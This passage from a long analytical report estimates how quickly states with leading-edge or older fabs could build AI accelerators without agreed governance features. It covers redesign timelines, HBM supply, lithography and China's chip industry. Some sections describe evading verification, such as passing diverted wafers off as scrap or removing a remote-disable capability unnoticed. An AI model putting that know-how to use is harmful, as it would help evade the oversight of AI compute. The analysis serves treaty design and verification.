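| Revise a current design | 1–6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 10–15 months |
| Design a new accelerator | 9–24 months | 6–10 months | 3 months | 18–37 months |

We can check the time to re-run a design against Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia stopped making it in April 2025, when the United States effectively banned its sale there. When the government relented in July, chief executive Jensen Huang said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). That is three or four months longer than the wait in the table, even though the H20 had been in production only months earlier.

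Part of the reason was commercial, since Nvidia had given up its reserved production slots and TSMC had already assigned the lines to other work (TrendForce (2025)). A state that commands its own fab can order the lines cleared. Memory may explain much of the rest, because new HBM takes over six months and packaging and testing take several more weeks, which adds up to nearly nine months. If so, owning the fab would help less than it seems, and the times in the first two rows should be about three months longer for a state without a memory stockpile.

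A small revision to a chip can be quick. In August 2024, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the mask for its Blackwell chip to improve yield (Fortune, 2024), and it scheduled the production ramp for its fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October. It expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in that quarter, according to the finance chief's commentary quoted by Fierce Sensors. Such a change is faster if it is confined to the upper wiring layers, because the fab can hold half-finished wafers just below those layers and complete them when the new masks arrive. Disconnecting a governance block might require changing only those layers. If so, a state that already had compliant wafers in progress could have its first altered chips in two or three months.

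Jalapeño is a reason not to read the bottom row too optimistically. Its first version worked and did well in tests, yet by August 2026 OpenAI had a revised version in the fab, with about 25% better performance per watt. OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output in late 2027, two years after tape-out and more than three after the first hiring. A government in a breakout would accept a less polished chip and wouldn't have to compete with Nvidia for capacity at its own fab. But OpenAI had help from Broadcom and TSMC and plenty of money, and few states could count on all three.

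### What AI can speed up

AI already does some chip-design tasks far faster than people. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its standard cells, the 2,500 to 3,000 small building blocks of a chip's logic. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. Nvidia's AI system NB-Cell now does it overnight on one GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. A state that moved a design from a foreign foundry to its own fab would face the same task. However, this is only one step in such a move, and Nvidia says AI that designs chips without human input is still a long way off.

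Jalapeño is the best evidence so far of how much AI speeds up the design of a whole accelerator. OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up parts of the design, and told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had shrunk the chip's matrix engine by 10% and another type of compute unit by 8%. Those reductions are gains in quality and don't show how much time AI saved. AI probably saved OpenAI some months, but it's unclear how many, because Broadcom's reusable logic, a strong team and a large budget also helped, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

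There is less public evidence on verification, which means checking before tape-out that a design works as intended. Verification usually takes more effort than writing the design. Nvidia has trained language models on its internal documentation for every GPU it has made, which should help engineers understand old circuits and find bugs. A state that wanted to remove a block from its own company's chip could use a similar model to trace everything connected to the block. This would save effort but carry a risk, because an error the model missed would require another fabrication run.

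AI may help a breakout most with software. A new accelerator needs kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each mathematical operation, and OpenAI's are up to 3,000 lines long. Codex, OpenAI's coding system, wrote the kernels for one type of operation only after Shan and colleagues' benchmark required them, and it did so without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. In some settings, Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. Lack of software has long been a reason to stay with Nvidia, but it would now be a much smaller obstacle for a state with good coding models.

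The steps after tape-out are harder to speed up. Faster computing helps with preparing masks, because software has to calculate how light will distort each shape. Nvidia says its cuLitho software has made this calculation up to 20 times faster at Samsung. But a machine still has to write each mask with electron beams, which takes ten hours or more, and the fab still has to deposit, print and etch every layer. AI might shorten the queues through better scheduling, or help engineers raise the yield sooner. So far, though, the cycle times that SEMI measured have kept growing while chipmakers adopted these tools.

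Even if AI reduced design time to nothing, a new accelerator in the example above would still take 9 to 13 months, most of it in the fab, the packaging plant and the test lab. A state would gain almost nothing from AI if it only re-ran an old design or had finished its design before withdrawing from the agreement. A state with a capable fab but too few chip designers would gain the most.

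## How soon could a state with leading-edge fabs do it?

Leading-edge fabs run the newest processes in volume production, all of which use EUV lithography. Nearly all of these fabs are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Intel also has one in Ireland, and Japan is trying to build its own.

In the best case, a government with leading-edge fabs could have 100,000 accelerators without working governance features about six months after withdrawing from an agreement. It would need a usable chip design, enough memory, somewhere to package the chips, and machines that keep running after their foreign suppliers leave, and no state controls all of these by itself.

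### Taiwan

Taiwan has by far the most leading-edge production. TSMC has made 2 nm chips in volume at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung since late 2025, according to the transcript of its third-quarter 2026 earnings call in 张's *台积电法说会*. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that its 2 nm lines will reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and places much of its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity at Tainan. TSMC also has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, one of which should be able to process over 40,000 packaging wafers a month by late 2026. If each wafer holds 20 accelerators, 100,000 accelerators would take up about four days of that plant's capacity.

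Taiwan does not control the designs. TSMC has the layouts and masks for Nvidia's chips because it makes them, but Nvidia has the source code and signs the firmware. This may not matter much for an old chip, because TSMC can reuse the masks if they still exist, and the state can copy signed firmware from any machine that already uses the chip. Revising a current chip would be harder, because Taiwan's engineers would have to find the governance feature in the layout without Nvidia's help.

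Much of South Korea's HBM passes through Taiwan. Nvidia sells millions of accelerators a year with several stacks each, so TSMC's packaging plants probably receive well over a million stacks a month. A two-week stockpile there would be at least 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips like the H100. The American company Micron also makes HBM in Taiwan, and the government could seize that too.

### South Korea

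South Korea comes closest to having the whole supply chain. Samsung can fabricate logic at 2 nm, make HBM and package the two together, and SK Hynix is the largest HBM maker. South Korea could also reuse an existing Korean design, the start-up Rebellions' Rebel-Quad accelerator, which Samsung makes at 4 nm. Rebel-Quad suits running models better than training them, so a large training run would need more chips or a different design.

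A foreign design would first have to be adapted to Samsung's process. Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving cars, gives some idea of how long that takes. In April 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla had taped out the design to both Samsung and TSMC, and that the two versions would differ slightly because the companies "translate designs to physical form differently". *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung's version reached its own tape-out by July. Adapting a design during a breakout would probably take longer than three months, because Samsung had Tesla's help and had apparently started before April, since a prototype that Musk showed had a mark indicating Korean manufacture in March.

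The likely bottleneck is packaging, where Samsung has much less experience with large accelerators than TSMC.

### The United States

The United States has most of the best designs and a growing number of fabs. TSMC's first Arizona fab has mass-produced 4 nm chips since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. A second fab there will start 3 nm production in 2027. Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, can run Intel's 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2 nm, and Tom's Hardware puts its full capacity at about 40,000 wafers a month. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was due to begin trial operations this December and mass production in 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December*.

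Of these three companies only Intel is American, and the US government owns 10% of it.

TSMC's Arizona fab already makes Nvidia's chips, so the United States could make more of them there without moving the design to another process. But TrendForce reported that TSMC sent its first Arizona chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to start packaging chips in Arizona by 2028, according to DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*. Until then, the main domestic alternative is Intel, which packages chips in New Mexico. An accelerator designed for TSMC's packaging would need a new package there, which might take six to ten months to design and test.

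Memory is a bigger gap. Micron has so far made its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, and its new fab in Idaho won't produce wafers before 2027. A breakout by the United States alone would therefore depend on stockpiled memory.

### Japan

Rapidus, the foundry that promises very short cycle times, has not started commercial production. On 3 December 2026 it postponed production of some advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, but it still expects to make others by March 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

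The postponed chips include those for AI data centres. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, the rules and models they need to design chips for its process. Rapidus had planned one kit for cars and robots and another for AI data centres, and the AI kit is late, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). In November, Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) reported difficulties with SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that accelerators need in large amounts.

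If Rapidus starts making AI chips in April 2028, the earliest date its new schedule allows, the first finished ones would arrive around September or October. At 1,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, which is plausible for a new process, making 100,000 accelerators would take another eight months, until mid-2029, two and a half years from now. The government could have that many sooner, perhaps in about two years, by accepting a slower chip designed with the other kit.

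TSMC is also building a second fab at Kumamoto for 3 nm chips. Tom's Hardware lists construction there as stalled, but TSMC said in October that the project was going smoothly and would reach volume production in 2028.

For now, Japan matters more as a supplier. Its companies make much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a fab print patterns, and many of the machines that apply it. Micron also makes some of its HBM there.

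### How long a fab could run without its suppliers

All of these fabs depend on ASML. Its EUV machines contain light sources from San Diego and mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so even the United States could not build a replacement quickly. Some parts of the light source wear out within months, and ASML keeps engineers near its customers' fabs to replace them.

In 2022 TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invader could not operate the company's fabs, because they rely on real-time contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The fabs do depend on these suppliers, though Liu had an obvious reason to say an invader couldn't run them.

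Materials would probably last longer than the machines. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, including photoresist for EUV. Press reports put Korean companies' stocks at one to three months. Production didn't stop, partly because Japan kept approving some shipments, so nobody found out how long the stocks would have lasted. TSMC reported inventory equal to 82 days of its cost of sales in September 2026, but that figure includes half-finished wafers and is a poor measure of its stocks of chemicals or spare parts.

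However, a breakout doesn't need normal production. The roughly 3,200 wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators are only 3.6% of what TSMC's 2 nm lines should soon be able to process in a month. If a fab stopped all other work, one month's supply of photoresist could cover the whole run many times, as long as the resist didn't expire. The fab could also take parts from some EUV machines to keep others running. EUV machines print mainly the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, so they would finish most of their work before the last wafers left the fab.

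An isolated fab could therefore probably keep a small production run going for three to nine months, though this is a guess because no EUV fab has ever lost its suppliers. The run takes four or five months, so a state that withdraws with a finished design has a reasonable chance of finishing the run. If it spends a year on design after withdrawing, its machines may stop working before production starts.

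A state that breaks an agreement might lose its fab's EUV machines on the first day, if ASML can disable them remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could do this to EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. To prevent it, the state would have to find and remove that capability beforehand, without ASML noticing.

### Time ranges

The table gives the months from the start of work to 100,000 finished accelerators in an open breakout. It assumes the government controls the fab from the first day, the machines keep working, enough HBM is already in the country, and the first tape-out succeeds. The fab starts 5,000 wafers a month with a 50% yield, so finishing all 100,000 accelerators takes only about three weeks longer than finishing the first ones.

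| Starting point | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run an older design | 6–7 months | 6–11 months | 9–18 months |
| Revise a current design | 10–19 months | 8–17 months | 9–18 months |
| Design a new accelerator | 16–35 months | 16–39 months | 16–39 months |

The differences come from three further assumptions, all of them rough:

- South Korea and the United States can package between 20,000 and 100,000 accelerators a month, so packaging takes one to five months. In Taiwan it isn't a limit.
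- Taiwan needs 3 to 12 months to revise a foreign design, against 1 to 6 for a state with the original designers.
- The United States needs 6 to 10 months to adapt an existing chip to Intel's packaging, but can do this while designing and fabricating the dies.

For the United States, the first two rows are the same because the new package takes at least as long as most revisions. The country would gain little by re-running an old chip and might as well remove the feature from a newer, faster one. Revising one of its own chips would take South Korea only a few months longer than re-running it. Taiwan has the strongest reason to use old masks.

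If the United States, Taiwan and South Korea acted together, American designers could revise a current chip, TSMC could make and package it, and Korean companies could supply the memory. That would take about 8 to 13 months. They would still depend on ASML and on Japanese materials, but few outsiders could match their production.

Some routes are faster than the table suggests. If the governance feature is a separate part, Taiwan could take accelerators from the packaging line before anyone attaches that part, and might have 100,000 within weeks. If the design allows it, altering half-finished wafers could produce the first chips in two or three months. Taiwan has the most half-finished wafers, but most of the designers who know which connections to cut are American.

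### Would the company cooperate?

A government doesn't necessarily control the fabs on its territory. Taiwan's government owns only about 6% of TSMC. TSMC would risk losing nearly all its foreign customers by helping with a breakout, and its third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, or about half a billion dollars a day. Taiwan also relies on American support against China. Taiwan and TSMC therefore have strong reasons not to try, even though Taiwan has the shortest time in the table.

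In an open withdrawal, a government can take over a fab or order the company that runs it to cooperate. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. But a takeover doesn't guarantee that the engineers will work well, or at all. TSMC runs its largest sites through a central system that standardises settings and production across fabs. If its Arizona site depends on that system, managers in Taiwan could make a seized fab there much less useful. TSMC also protects its role as operator. When analysts asked about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, chief executive C.C. Wei said various forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC had to run the plant.

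Refusal is a bigger problem for a secret programme, because the government can't use a public order or replace the management without attracting attention. It needs managers who are willing to take part and stay quiet. Japan may have an advantage here once Rapidus works, because Rapidus depends on the state. The government has put ¥2.6 trillion into the company (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026), which had no committed volume customer as of July (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026).

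### Would anyone notice?

Chip engineers sometimes reveal what they are working on. The public learned that Samsung's version of AI5 had taped out because a principal engineer at Samsung's foundry wrote about it on LinkedIn, naming the customer, the fab and the process. The engineer deleted the post after news outlets reported it. People on a secret government project would be more careful than an engineer proud of ordinary work, but there would be hundreds of them, and some might object to the project. Leaks matter mainly before an open withdrawal, if the state is preparing the design in secret to save time.

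Customers would also notice if enough wafers went missing. TSMC says demand for its advanced processes is extremely strong, and its first four Arizona fabs are reportedly fully booked, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). A state acting openly could let customers go short, but one acting in secret would have to pass the missing wafers off as normal losses. Taking 3,200 wafers over a year would mean taking about 270 a month, or 0.3% of a line that processes 90,000 a month. A large fab could plausibly report that many as scrap, at least to its customers. At that rate, re-running an old design in Taiwan would take 17 or 18 months instead of 6 or 7. The same number would be harder to hide at a small fab processing 5,000 wafers a month, where it would be more than 5% of output.

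The memory would be harder to explain than the wafers. Half a million HBM stacks over a year is more than 40,000 a month, and both memory makers and their customers keep count of such an expensive part. South Korea could divert stacks from its own production lines. Taiwan would have to falsify foreign companies' records or persuade those companies to help, so a secret programme there would probably run short of memory well before wafers.

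## How soon could a state with trailing-edge fabs do it?

Trailing-edge fabs make chips without EUV lithography, using processes that range from 7 nm-class to decades old. China has the most important of these fabs. It also designs its own accelerators, and no agreement requires governance features on them, so it can already make chips without such features. The important questions are how many it can make and how good they are.

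At its 2026 rate, Huawei, the largest Chinese AI chip designer, makes about as much computing power every six weeks as 100,000 Nvidia H100s provide. Much of this output depends on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that is running out. With Chinese HBM alone, making the same amount would take about ten months.

### How a fab prints 7 nm-class chips without EUV

The closest spacing of lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

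*p* = 2 × *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. With a *k* of 0.28, *p* comes to 80 nm, but the finest wires on a 7 nm-class chip are only about 40 nm apart ("7 nm" is a trade name and isn't the size of anything on the chip). An EUV machine can print wires that close together in one exposure because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

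A fab with only DUV machines has to build the pattern in stages, which is called multiple patterning. It can print every second line, etch those into the wafer, and then print the lines in between. Or it can print temporary ridges, coat their sides, and remove the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each ridge stood. Repeating this process gives four lines for every one the machine printed. Further masks then cut away the parts of the walls the design doesn't need.

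A 7 nm-class chip made with DUV has nearly twice as many mask layers as a 28 nm chip, and each extra exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. More exposures also mean more defects, as heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains. If every layer ruined 1% of the dies, a 28 nm chip with 45 layers would have a yield of 64%, and a 7 nm-class chip with 85 layers would have a yield of 43%. Better alignment between exposures reduces defects. ASML's best machines align to within 1 nm, but it isn't allowed to sell China machines more accurate than 1.5 nm.

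### SMIC's capacity and yield

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes nearly all of the country's 7 nm-class chips. Estimates of how many wafers it can process differ by a factor of three:

- SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, gives a "conservative" 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
- Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which relays Nikkei, puts the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.
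- 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column from July 2026, gives SMIC a target of 70,000 a month by the end of this year.

Some of the gap may come from counting installed capacity in one case and actual output in the other. The column is the weakest of the three sources, since it cites little evidence and its numbers are inconsistent. It gives Huawei 43% of the capacity, or 15,000 wafers a month, but 15,000 is 21% of 70,000. It also says Cambricon, another accelerator designer, gets 9 to 11%, and Alibaba's chip unit 5 to 8%. The figure of 15,000 wafers is at least plausible, because SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's Ascend accelerators to need no more than 20,000 a month.

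Competition for these wafers is intense. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability. Cambricon alone wants to make half a million accelerators this year, according to *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, is reportedly starting 7 nm production too, though heise online expects only small volumes by the end of the year. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, relayed an industry view that a severe capacity shortage will last until at least mid-2028, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

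SMIC doesn't publish its yield. The 钛媒体 column says the yield had only just passed 50% in 2025, but doesn't give the chip size. SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, according to the research group Epoch AI. After taking apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that the process works for phones but won't be viable for data-centre chips, because yields on large dies will be too low.

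Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each. TSMC made many of these dies, which Huawei obtained through an intermediary. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect density would give a yield of 12% on an 800 mm² die. On a 400 mm² die, it would be 35%. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so at that yield each wafer would supply around 25 accelerators.

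At that yield, the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects this year would need about 3,500 wafers a month, so wafers would not be the main limit even if Nikkei's low figure is right. If TechInsights is right and the yield is closer to 10%, the chips would need 12,500 wafers a month, and Huawei might run short of wafers as well as memory.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

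Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, the better of two versions of the 950, does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same arithmetic performance on paper, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

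Chinese companies other than Huawei account for a smaller share of computing power than of unit sales. The market researcher IDC counted about 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, 812,000 from Huawei and about 840,000 from other Chinese companies. But Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing at 80%. If that still holds, all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's total. Their share of world output will be lower, since Google, AMD and Amazon also make accelerators.

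Huawei has moved up the planned launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960. In September 2025 it scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and set the 960PR for the third, AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports. It plans to launch the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

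The earlier date may not add much computing power, because Huawei is short of memory and the 960DT is no faster per gigabyte than the 950DT. The 960DT should be twice as fast as the 950, but it has 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 950DT has 144 GB, or 96 GB in the version that Epoch AI expects to ship this year.

Raw totals also overstate how useful Huawei's chips are for training. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei has probably improved its software since, and it now sells systems designed to link up to 8,192 chips closely. But it can't give every pair of chips in such a system a full-speed connection, so performance depends a lot on how well the software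 keeps traffic between nearby chips.

### The memory shortage

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Of the 1.5 million accelerators in its estimate, only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower, more easily available memory and suit only some work.

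Even 240,000 may be too high. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. But CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, it will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 this year and 100,000 in 2028.

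If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make nearly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. These totals are large for a breakout, even though they would be small for a commercial rival to Nvidia, because a state that wants one forbidden training run doesn't have to match Nvidia's sales.

### How long a Chinese breakout would take

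Suppose China wants the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which is 200,000 Ascend 950DTs. At the yield above, it would need about 8,000 wafers, which would take one to two months at 5,000 wafers a month. Making the memory would take ten months at this year's domestic production rate, or five to six weeks at the rate expected for 2028.

If China had already switched to compliant accelerators under an agreement, it would first have to switch production to chips without the governance features. It could restart production of the Ascend 950, or have Huawei's engineers remove the feature from a newer design. Memory makers would keep producing meanwhile, so the state could stockpile their output until the dies were ready. The table assumes that Huawei's whole share of Chinese HBM goes to the breakout and that packaging does not limit output.

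| Starting point | Wait for first chips | Total at 2026 memory output | Total at 2028 memory output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production that never had the feature | none | 10 months | 1–2 months |
| Re-run the Ascend 950 | 4–7 months | 10 months | 5–9 months |
| Revise a compliant Ascend | 5–13 months | 10–15 months | 6–15 months |

While memory is this scarce, putting governance features on Chinese accelerators would therefore lengthen a breakout by a few months at most. By 2028, it could lengthen one from a few weeks to half a year. A hidden stockpile of HBM would shorten the times in the middle column, and so would using 950PRs for whatever work they can do.

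Foreign suppliers could also interfere here. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that China's 7 nm chips depended on DUV machines stockpiled from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The MATCH Act, which was still a bill in August 2026, would ban companies from servicing the immersion machines at SMIC and four other Chinese firms.

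However, Chinese fabs have had years to prepare. They already repair older ASML machines with independent engineers and grey-market parts, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes. No fab in Taiwan or South Korea has had to do this. Photoresist is probably a weaker point, because Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for DUV photoresist. A run of 8,000 wafers wouldn't need much, but SMIC couldn't keep up normal production for long if Japan stopped selling.

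### China's own DUV machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The next day, Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

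The Chinese immersion machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. Nobody has published its speed or alignment accuracy. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier prototype to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries reportedly limited this year's output to five machines. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

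Five machines could be enough for a breakout if they were accurate. If each exposes 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of what ASML's best can do, and runs 70% of the time, it makes about 51,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the five machines together could finish around 6,400 wafers a month, so the 8,000 wafers in the example would take five or six weeks. But machines that couldn't align 40 exposures well enough would produce very few working chips, and nobody outside the project knows whether these machines can.

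The July news came sooner than some people expected. The *Financial Times* had reported in 2025 that the Chinese developers were aiming for mass production in 2027 at the earliest. The news doesn't refute the longest forecast, published by AI Futures Project in June, which puts domestic machines in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s. That forecast is partly based on ASML's history. ASML needed 8 to 11 years to get from machines like the 2025 Chinese prototype to 7 nm production, and at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036. Five machines in testing are far from that milestone, but they make the early end of the range more likely. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China in March and predicted fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

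Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older Chinese lithography company, makes dry machines, which have no water layer and can't print the finest patterns. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim that more than 90% of the key parts in its wafer production machines are domestic. SMEE also says its customers have processed over 10 million wafers on these machines, which is hard to reconcile with AI Futures Project's finding that it had failed to break into the market for them. If the claim is true, dry machines could print the coarser layers of a 7 nm-class chip and leave SMIC's ASML machines free for the rest.

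### The EUV effort

Reuters revealed in December 2025 that China has a prototype EUV machine in a laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 nobody had reported that it had exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, and Huawei coordinates it. One Chinese group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed another light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years.

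Predictions span more than a decade. China's government wants the prototype to produce chips by 2028, while Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial production in the late 2030s. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

Estimates disagree partly over what counts as having an EUV machine. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. A company that sells chips needs machines that run cheaply and reliably for years, while a breakout needs a few thousand wafers at almost any cost, so China could have a usable EUV machine years before it has a commercial one. The usable machine would probably come in the early 2030s, although the evidence for any date is thin. AI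 could bring that date forward, since a lot of the work is simulation and software, and AI Futures Project names AI's effect as a large source of uncertainty in its forecast.

Until then, China's accelerators will stay at 5 to 7 nm. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030.

### States with only 28 nm or older fabs

Many more countries have fabs, but only for processes much older than 7 nm. Germany and Singapore, for example, make chips at 22 or 28 nm, and Russia's best fabs use even older processes. These states could also make accelerators, but would need far more of them.

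An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses up to 700 watts. Older Nvidia accelerators give an idea of what good designers can get from older processes:

- At 7 nm, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 400 watts. TSMC makes it without EUV.
- At 12 nm, a process close to 14 nm, the V100 does 125 trillion on 300 watts.
- At 28 nm, no comparable chip exists, because accelerators of that period lacked 16-bit matrix circuits. If a V100-sized die had half as many circuits and each operation took 2.5 times as much energy, it would do about 62 trillion on 375 watts.

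The table shows what it would take to match 10,000 H100s. In the 7 nm row, the number of chips is based on the Ascend 950DT and the energy efficiency on the A100. The last two columns rest on rougher assumptions. Data-centre power is chip power times 1.43, the ratio for H100s. An H100 is priced at $25,000 and a 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption), while one of the older types costs $2,000 to $5,000 to make.

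| Process | Accelerators | Chip power | Data-centre power | Cost of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm-class (H100) | 10,000 | 7 MW | 10 MW | $250 million |
| 7 nm-class | 20,000 | 13 MW | 18 MW | $400 million |
| 14 nm-class | 79,000 | 24 MW | 34 MW | $160–400 million |
| 28 nm | 158,000 | 59 MW | 85 MW | $320–790 million |

Money is not the obstacle, and neither are wafers, since 158,000 dies would take only about 3,600 of them at a 70% yield. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost around $60 million a year for the 28 nm cluster, compared with $7 million for the H100s.

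The older chips have the advantage of not needing HBM. A 28 nm accelerator has a sixteenth of an H100's speed, so it needs only a sixteenth of the H100's memory bandwidth to stay equally busy, or about 210 gigabytes per second. Ordinary graphics-card memory was already faster than that ten years ago. A state that makes these chips therefore avoids both the HBM shortage and most of the advanced packaging.

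Design takes most of the time. A state that has to hire its own team might need 16 to 24 months to reach tape-out. A 28 nm wafer then spends about 40 days in the fab, and a fab processing 1,000 wafers a month would take under four months to process 3,600. The state would have its accelerators in two to three years, or in seven to eight months if it had already finished the design.

### Training and running models on old chips

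Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. That is slightly more than outside estimates of what OpenAI used to train the original GPT-4 in 2023. With today's methods, that much computation would produce a considerably better model. A training limit set near that level would therefore matter to a state whose fabs can make nothing better than 28 nm chips.

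But 158,000 slow chips wouldn't reach 40% of their peak performance, because each would do a smaller piece of the work and spend more of its time exchanging results with the others, and some would fail every day. At 20%, the same run would take six months. Matching 100,000 H100s at 28 nm would take nearly 1.6 million accelerators and about 850 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. At around that scale, using 28 nm chips for training stops being practical, even for a determined government. At 14 nm, an equivalent cluster would need 340 megawatts, which a large state could supply, but its nearly 800,000 accelerators would be very hard to use together. At 7 nm, it would need about 180 megawatts and 200,000 accelerators, which China could realistically build.

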